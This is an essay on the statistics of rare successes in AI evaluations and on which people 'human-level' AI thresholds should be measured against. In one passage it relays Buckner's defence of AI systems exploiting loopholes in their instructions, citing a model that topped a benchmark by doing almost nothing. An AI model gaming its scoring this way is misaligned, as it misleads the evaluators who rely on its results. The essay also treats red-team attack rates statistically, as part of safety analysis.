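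The rarer success is, the less evidence each failure provides. About one new employer firm in 10,000 becomes worth $1 billion, so to show that AI agents do worse, about 30,000 of their companies in a row would have to fall short of that value. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through a similar problem in safety testing, where researchers try to get a model to produce something harmful. Suppose the model does so either 0.1% or 0.05% of the time, and both rates seem equally likely beforehand. After 520 tests with no harmful answers, the probability that the higher rate is correct has fallen only from 50% to 44%.

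### The same headline with opposite meanings

A single success can be evidence for a high success rate or a low one, depending on how many attempts it took. Suppose an agent builds one successful company, and we want to know whether its success rate is 0.1% or 1%. If its success rate is p, the chance of exactly one success in n independent attempts is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1).

| Result | Chance if the rate is 0.1% | Chance if the rate is 1% | Which rate it favors |
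|---|---|---|---|
| One success in 1 try | 0.1% | 1% | 1%, by 10 to 1 |
| One success in 255 tries | About 20% | About 20% | Neither |
| One success in 1,000 tries | 37% | 0.04% | 0.1%, by over 800 to 1 |

An agent with a 1% success rate should succeed about ten times in 1,000 attempts, so a single success would be a very poor result. From an agent with a 0.1% rate, we would expect one success. A newspaper could run the headline "AI builds successful company" after any single success, but it couldn't tell how good the result was unless the laboratory revealed the number of attempts. One success in 1,000 attempts favors the 0.1% rate over the 1% rate by the same odds whether the laboratory planned 1,000 attempts or planned to stop at its first success and happened to need 1,000.

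Knowing the number of attempts isn't enough to estimate an agent's success rate if the laboratory might not have reported every success. An agent with a 1% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, while one with a 0.1% rate has a 63% chance. Seeing at least one success therefore favors the higher rate by only 1.6 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

### Telling two success rates apart

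To find out whether agents succeed more often than people, researchers need enough attempts on both sides to see the difference through the luck. They usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size (the power). Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of attempts on each side, written here for those two choices:

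n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and m is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If people succeed 1% of the time and agents 2%, the square of the bracketed term is about 0.23. Dividing it by 0.01², or 0.0001, gives about 2,300 attempts per side.

| Rates to tell apart | Attempts needed per side |
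|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 20% and 40% | 80 |

The agents succeed twice as often as the people in every row, but when success is rare, researchers have few successes to compare. If people succeed 1% of the time and agents 2%, researchers who run 100 attempts for each group would expect one success from the people and two from the agents, and could easily see the reverse. With 2,300 attempts for each group, they would expect 23 and 46.

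Paying the people would be the expensive part of such a trial. If 2,300 AI businesses each lost $183, the average in MMM-Bench, the total loss would be about $420,000, plus the cost of computing. Paying 2,300 human founders about $6,300 each for the same 77 hours would cost $14.5 million.

Hickey and colleagues note that halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of attempts required. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows this for AI agents, where detecting a two-point difference in benchmark scores takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

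Researchers often run far fewer attempts than a fair comparison needs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested AI coding agents and found that with three runs each, the weaker of two agent-model combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, compared with 50% if the winner were picked by coin toss.

### Counting smaller successes

Nine runs can be enough in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* because each run produces a score rather than just a pass or fail. A trial of businesses could likewise record revenue, or it could count more common achievements, such as a first sale or a repeat customer. If 20% of people and 40% of agents made a first sale, 80 businesses per side would be enough.

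The models in MMM-Bench differed in sales, even though none made a profit. Four of Fable's five businesses sold something, compared with one of Gemini's and none of Astra's. If Fable and Astra were equally good at selling, and four of their ten businesses made a sale, all four would belong to one model only about 5% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence from ten businesses, though it's weaker than it looks because Fable and Astra have the largest gap of the three pairs of models.

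But businesses that made a sale did not lose less money. The five that sold something lost an average of $237, compared with $156 for the ten that sold nothing, presumably because they had spent more on finding customers. A trial that counted first sales would have given a precise result, but not a useful one for comparing profit.

Medicine has the same problem with drugs that improve a blood test result without helping patients live longer. As Kaur explains, a substitute measure is useful only if it predicts the real outcome in the population being studied. Repeat customers might predict success well among human founders, whose customers come back because they liked the product, but an agent could get just as many repeat customers by selling every order at a loss.

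Researchers can also estimate how often a rare success happens from the steps that lead to it. Suppose 10% of businesses make a first sale, 10% of those get repeat customers and 10% of those become profitable. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so it would take an average of 1,000 attempts to see one business become profitable. Researchers could instead start agents at each stage, for example with a business that already has its first customer. A hundred attempts at each of the three stages would produce about ten successes per stage.

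*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on ten tasks that AI agents could sometimes complete. When an agent had to pass every step in order, the estimates of its success rate were good. When only the final answer counted, as it usually does, the estimates were too low because agents found ways to succeed without following the expected steps. The true rate then fell outside the margin of error on seven of the ten tasks. Businesses can also succeed without following the expected steps. For example, a wedding photographer may do very well with hardly any repeat customers.

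What an agent keeps after a failure also matters. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step task in which an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the record supports that claim only up to 10 attempts. Founders whose first product fails often keep some of their progress, such as their suppliers and customer list.

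### The best of several tries

Comparing an agent's best result with a person's only result favors the agent even if both have the same ability. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, an agent with three attempts has a 49% chance of at least one success, compared with 20% for a person with one attempt. CEO-Bench ranks agents by the best of three runs, so comparing its results with those of a human chief executive would be unfair, since a chief executive usually gets to run a company only once.

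The rule for combining attempts can change which AI model wins. *Bank-World* (2026) had models attempt each of 25 banking tasks eight times. In one setting, a Gemini model succeeded at least once on 76% of the tasks and an Opus model on 68%. But Opus succeeded all eight times on 24% of the tasks and Gemini on none. A bank would surely prefer Opus's record, though Gemini's might suit a mathematician who needs only one proof.

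Researchers can match the number of tries by using the runs they already have. Suppose an agent succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and a person had three tries. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 64 of them include at least one success, so the agent's score to compare with the person's is 53%. In general, if an agent has c successes in N runs, its estimated chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − C(N − c, k) ÷ C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* describes this estimate as unbiased, meaning it's right on average.

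### What each success costs

Giving both sides the same number of tries may be unfair to AI, because cheap attempts are a real advantage. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the cost per success instead, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a cost per success of $10,000.

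In TasteVal, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 and one by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282. If experts succeeded 20% of the time, each success would cost about $45,600. The AI model would match that cost per success if it succeeded only 0.6% of the time. The experts' success rate would be more than 30 times as high, but someone who only wanted the result would have no reason to prefer them.

Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert almost always succeeds, so they treat the cost of one human attempt as the human cost per success. This is sensible for the math and science questions they studied, but it would be badly wrong for writing a bestseller or building a billion-dollar company, where the cost per success also includes the attempts of everyone who failed.

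The cost of finding the success matters too. A computer can check a formal proof, and a company's accounts show whether it made money, but an editor can't tell from an unpublished novel that it will be a bestseller. Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 novels for $10 each, and one of them is excellent. The writing costs $10,000, but if an editor spends $300 worth of time reading each novel, the total is $310,000. Bay and Yearick found a similar gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it on their 500 math problems. The Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 88% of them in 256 tries, but its most common answer was correct on only 45%.

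Cost per success has no finite value if an agent never succeeds, and a handful of attempts can't show whether the true success rate is zero or just low. The measure also leaves out burdens on other people, such as the time strangers spent dealing with the Qwen agent's invoices.

### When one success is enough

For some purposes the success rate hardly matters. People can use a proven theorem without knowing how many attempts to prove it failed. One AI agent that built a billion-dollar company would refute the claim that no AI agent ever could, even if a million others went bankrupt.

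Kaur makes this point about harmful outputs. A reproduced example shows that a model can produce them, whatever the rate, and the strength of that evidence depends mainly on the chance of a false alarm. If testers would have a 1% chance of reporting such an example from a model that couldn't produce it, the report favors "it can" over "it can't" by 100 to 1. For a company, a false alarm might mean that a human employee quietly made the important decisions.

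A single success shows that the agent can succeed, but not how likely it is to do so again. Someone who invests after seeing one success is betting on that likelihood.

Safety teams have good reason to care about a single success, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose attackers will make 1,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and its developer wants less than a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300,000 tests without a success. Kaur uses 100,000 tests as an example of a practical limit, and argues that developers need other kinds of evidence for dangers too rare to test this way.

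## Which people an AI threshold should be measured against

Anyone who compares AI with people has to choose which people to compare it with, as well as the number of attempts. Researchers and companies have published thresholds that measure AI against ordinary adults, graduates, skilled workers and Nobel Prize winners. They rarely estimate how many people would pass, and for several of these thresholds almost nobody would.

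### Five published yardsticks

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) compare AI only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they compare an AI system's English essays with those of fluent, literate adults. They call a system "Competent" if it reaches "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone.

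*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against a well-educated adult. It requires AGI to match that person's "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and tests this with tasks adapted from the ones psychologists give people. Ten abilities, including reasoning, reading and memory, each contribute up to 10% of the score, and only 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

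OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, kept the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the new text as focused more on the present than the charter.

*My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes giving an AI system $100,000 and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". People could approve some steps and sign documents, but the AI would do the work. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wanted to test what AI can achieve in the world rather than its intelligence, and he expected AI to pass long before AGI.

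The fifth yardstick mixes several kinds of people. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They would expect ordinary adults to do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Two more, writing legal briefs and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require experts. The other four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans": writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form computers can check.

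Nobody has measured how many people would meet these thresholds, so the last column gives rough estimates:

| Threshold | Yardstick | People who would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| "Competent" AI (Morris and colleagues) | The median skilled adult | Half on one task they know, almost nobody on most tasks |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | 37% of American adults if every graduate passed, probably far fewer |
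| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Workers in most occupations | Nobody |
| $100,000 into $1 million (Suleyman) | Very successful online sellers | Probably well under 1% of adults |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Ordinary adults, experts and prizewinners | Probably nobody |

### Why so few people would pass

The 37% is the share of Americans aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, according to census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024). Many of these graduates would not score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. A chemist who knows the molecule's shape might not know what contrapposto is. If 80% of graduates could answer each of ten unrelated questions, only about 11% could answer all ten.

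*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this kind of definition for stating its reference class precisely. That is an advantage over "smarter than humans", but a definition can specify a group precisely and still set a standard that most people in the group would fail to meet.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, divides human thinking into ten faculties and proposes comparing AI with a sample of adults on each. It says that a system above the median on all ten would match the abilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would be. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one in 11 would be, and about one in 100,000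 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

Morris and colleagues' threshold of "most cognitive tasks" could be even harder for a person to meet, depending on which tasks count, which they don't specify. Most people have trained for only a few kinds of work, so someone who translates Korean well is unlikely to also practice tax law as well as the median tax lawyer.

OpenAI's charter goes furthest in this direction because it compares AI with an entire workforce, which has a wider range of skills than any one worker. An excellent nurse usually can't also audit a bank and rewire a house. The charter's phrase "outperform humans" is also unclear. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that a similar term, "super-human", can mean better than the average person, the average expert, any person or all of humanity together. Morris and colleagues think the charter best matches their 99th-percentile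 level, though the charter mentions no percentile. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires AI to beat "the smartest humans" at all cognitive skills, which no human could do.

To pass Suleyman's test in six months, a seller would have to increase the money by an average of 47% a month. Suleyman's word "make" could mean either sales or profit, and a shop can sell $1 million of goods at a loss. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) objected that by this measure "most of us aren't intelligent, either". Most people would indeed fail, but Suleyman wrote the following month that he was not testing intelligence as such, so the objection doesn't apply to the test as he described it then. Morris and colleagues seem to underestimate the test's difficulty when they place it at their "Competent" level, since the median online seller does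 not multiply an investment by ten in a few months.

In the Marcus and Brundage bet, an AI that did every ordinary and expert task would score six and still need two of the four hardest tasks to meet the threshold. A reader commented that "not many people" could write the kinds of books or screenplays or make the kinds of discoveries on the list, and that an AI that managed any one of the three would be verging on superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage had combined criteria for AGI with criteria for matching leading humans, so their list did not describe what a typical educated adult can do.

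### A dispute about a billion-dollar company

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks of AGI as the ability to figure out how to do something you don't already know how to do. He wrote that existing AI did not meet this definition because, for example, no AI system could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If people were like current AI, he added, they could do small parts of this work, but something like angels would have to keep assigning tasks and holding the project together.

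Chapin Lenthall-Cleary objected that hardly any people could found such a company either, and that a sensible definition of AGI shouldn't exclude nearly everyone. In a separate essay, Lenthall-Cleary argues that people often set such standards by accident when they define AGI as AI that can do anything a human can do. That sounds like ordinary ability, but it would require the AI to match both a genius at physics and a genius at business. Lenthall-Cleary would use "strong AGI" for a system that can do whatever the average person can do on a computer, and "superintelligence" for one that matches the best people.

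Byrnes replied that the company was an example and not part of his definition. He had chosen a task obviously beyond current AI to show how much headroom remained to people who wonder what could be left for an AI system that passes a very hard exam. Lenthall-Cleary agreed that AGI should be able to figure things out, but said people differ enormously in this ability. For example, a genius given an explanation of basic calculus might work out how to solve a differential equation, but most people would not.

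Another commenter thought a definition of AGI that most people would meet was useless, because the interesting things humanity does and the dangers writers have long associated with AGI both depend on abilities most people lack. Lenthall-Cleary answered that warnings about those dangers were mainly about superintelligence.

### Requirements, proofs and examples

Part of this dispute comes from the different ways people can use the same company in an argument. They can use it as a necessary condition, which everything in a category must meet, or as a sufficient condition, which is enough on its own to qualify something for the category. Being born in Paris is sufficient for being born in France, but it isn't necessary, because people born in Lyon were also born in France. The company can also be just an example of something AI can't yet do.

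Lenthall-Cleary's argument works well against making the ability to build a billion-dollar company a necessary condition for general intelligence. Ordinary adults can't build one, so the condition would imply that they lack general intelligence, which would be very odd. The commenter who wanted a higher standard can consistently reply that the "general intelligence" in AGI means something rarer than the ordinary human kind. But an AI system that fell short of this standard might still be as intelligent as most people.

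Anyone who argues that most adults have the ability to build such a company, and lack only money, interest or luck, has to make the same allowance for AI, including the 15 businesses that lost money in Andon Labs' test. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and warns that one failure doesn't prove an ability is absent.

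Byrnes needed only to show that some people had done something AI couldn't do, and a single founder is enough for that, so base rates don't undermine his illustration. His angels suggest another standard, though. Humanity as a whole builds large companies without outside help, even if most individuals never will. That standard would be fair for a million cooperating copies of an AI model, but not for a single agent.

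### One rare feat may not be enough

Fridman's test treats building a billion-dollar company as sufficient for AGI, which seems more plausible than treating it as necessary. A person who built one could almost certainly follow a film, plan a trip and learn a card game. But we infer this from how abilities correlate in people, and they may correlate differently in AI.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that GPT-4's good performance on the American bar exam didn't mean it could practice law as well as a human lawyer. The exam is a useful test for people because those who pass tend to have other abilities that it doesn't measure. Similarly, a driving examiner never checks whether a candidate can recognize a cow in the road, because everyone who can drive around town can do that too.

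Chess shows how badly the inference can fail. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, which almost no person could have done, but its programmers would have had to rewrite it completely for it to play another game. Newer models can do many more things, but their abilities are still uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but zero for storing memories. In November 2026 a Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and less than two weeks later a Claude agent had lost money selling funeral programs.

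An average score can hide a severe weakness in one ability. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would average 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that in people an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs everyday functioning, and it recalculates the overall scores using other kinds of average. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would reduce GPT-5's 57% to zero.

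Building a company requires a wider range of abilities than chess does, so it would be better evidence of general intelligence. But an AI system could also reach $1 billion by hiring an excellent human manager, or by getting lucky with one app. The current version of Suleyman's test, as quoted in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026), has a simpler loophole, because it requires only that an agent "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million. In American roulette, a bet on three of the 38 numbers pays 11 to 1. If a casino accepted the whole $100,000 on one spin, the agent would have $1.2 million about 8% of the time. Suleyman's original version rules this out, because the money has to come from selling things online.

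Several unrelated successes would be harder to explain away than one. Marcus and Brundage would count success at eight of their ten tasks as "strong evidence" of generality, but they don't allow ten completely separate systems to do them. Morris and colleagues were more cautious about Marcus's earlier list of five tasks. They thought failing some of the tasks might show that a system was not AGI, but passing all five might not be enough to show that it was. They suggest letting testers keep adding new tasks, so that a system can't pass by preparing for a fixed list.

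Tasks that most people can do work better as necessary conditions for general intelligence than tasks that few people can do, though someone with general intelligence may still fail a common task. A person with profound amnesia, for example, might be unable to store new memories and could then score at most 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but we wouldn't conclude that they had no general intelligence. Morris and colleagues expect that the pass mark for a broad test should be very high but below 100%, since people also have gaps in their abilities.

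### Do we flatter ourselves?

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people often judge machines against an inflated picture of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". He took the idea from animal research, where scientists had sometimes compared children tested on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees tested with strangers behind Plexiglas.

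In one of his examples, Buckner disputes critics' complaint that AI needs millions of examples to learn, while a child can learn from one. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, so a child who plays with a toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 or more views of it from changing angles, and the brain replays some of them during sleep. Buckner would count the ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples.

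He also defends AI systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours at a time building and scrapping statues because the game rewards it. We blame the designers for this rather than concluding that the players lack real intelligence. On this view, GPT-6.2 Astra's first place in MMM-Bench for doing almost nothing shows more about the scoring than about Astra.

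Buckner warns that critics can use words such as "real" and "genuine" to keep raising the standard for machine intelligence. When a machine passes one test, they can say that real intelligence requires more, until the standard is close to the limit of what any person can do. Demanding Nobel-caliber discoveries as a test of ordinary human intelligence would be an example.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, to argue that AGI is already here. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that this conclusion is "straightforward" once people make fair comparisons. According to a University of California article by Erika Johnson, they describe three tiers of evidence: the first is adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems, and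 the third is revolutionary science, which few humans achieve. They conclude that leading models have passed the first two.

They are right not to require the third tier, but most people would fail the second as well. Using gold medals to show that a model has the abilities of an ordinary adult assumes that medal-winning skill comes with those abilities in AI, as it does in people. A long list of chores that most adults can do would be a more relevant test, though a less impressive one.

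The best reply to Buckner is that comparisons can also favor the machine. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language models had beaten people on reading tests, and found problems that favored the models or made the comparisons unfair. It concluded that the evidence did not show that the models were either better or worse than people. Those models are now old, but such problems can affect any test.

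Sometimes it isn't clear which correction is fair. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses tests of grammar, where researchers may excuse a person's mistake as a slip but take a model's mistake as evidence that it doesn't know the rule. If the model does know the rule and sometimes fails to apply it, its mistake should be excused too. But if people's mistakes show that their knowledge of grammar is patchier than linguists assume, those mistakes should count against them.

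Buckner asked whether AI learns and decides in ways that resemble human thinking, and he deliberately left open whether its skills transfer to very different tasks. We would need that transfer to infer general intelligence from one rare feat. He also accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of AI than of people. A hospital could reasonably want a diagnostic program to be better than the average doctor, as long as it didn't call that standard "human-level".

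### Choosing people to suit the purpose

"Human-level" should be defined by comparison with ordinary adults, and Lenthall-Cleary's objection is decisive. The test should cover many tasks that most adults can do, or could do with a little practice. One participant in the online discussion suggested comparing AI with the median person after a month of training in each task, which is a sensible way to handle skills such as chess that many people could learn but never have. The sample proposed in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* would leave out the roughly 9% of Americans aged 25 and over who didn't finish high school, and many more people in some other countries. These people also have general intelligence, so the sample is better suited to measuring useful skills than to defining "human-level".

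Forecasting AI's effect on jobs requires comparing its ability and cost with those of the people who do those jobs now. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. OpenAI's charter is more useful for forecasting because it concerns paid work. Morris and colleagues expect job losses at their "Expert" level, where AI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but some could come much earlier, because an employer might replace a typical worker with an AI system that is slightly worse and costs a tenth as much. Losses could also come later than a capability test suggests if the law requires a person to do the job or customers insist on one.

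A bet can use almost any standard if both sides can agree on who won. Even one that hardly anyone meets can be fair, because the odds can compensate for its difficulty. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Vague wording is a bigger problem, since a term like "Pulitzer-caliber" leaves a lot to the judges. Marcus and Brundage later made the mathematics task clearer by proposing that an AI system convert 20 proofs from different fields and get all 20 right.

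Their bet could still mislead someone asking whether AI had reached the level of an ordinary adult. An AI system that did all four ordinary tasks, both expert tasks and one of the hardest four would score seven, and Brundage would lose even though hardly anyone alive could do as well.

A safety threshold should depend on what an AI system could cause to happen, so the people the threshold is measured against may be very rare. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages dangerous AI abilities, tied one threshold to a specific job. A system that could "fully automate entry-level AI research work" would require safeguards beyond the company's existing ones. The 2026 edition still lists capability thresholds beside the measures Anthropic plans to take.

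Probably fewer than one adult in 10,000 does entry-level AI research, so the ability to do it would be a poor definition of general intelligence. It makes sense as a warning threshold, because a company with a system that could do this research could run thousands of copies and perhaps develop more powerful AI much faster. The commenter who cared about rare and dangerous abilities was right to focus on them for this purpose.

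The system wouldn't need to be good at anything else, either. Morris and colleagues warn that AI might learn a lot of chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics. A company that waited for its AI to match ordinary adults at everything before adding safeguards could add them too late.

The word "fully" creates a similar risk. If AI did 95% of the work and people did the rest, the same researchers could in principle handle 20 times as much research, but the system would still be below the threshold. The same 2025 revision included a separate threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. That threshold is based on AI's effect on research rather than a comparison with a junior employee, so it could apply before the last 5% was automated.
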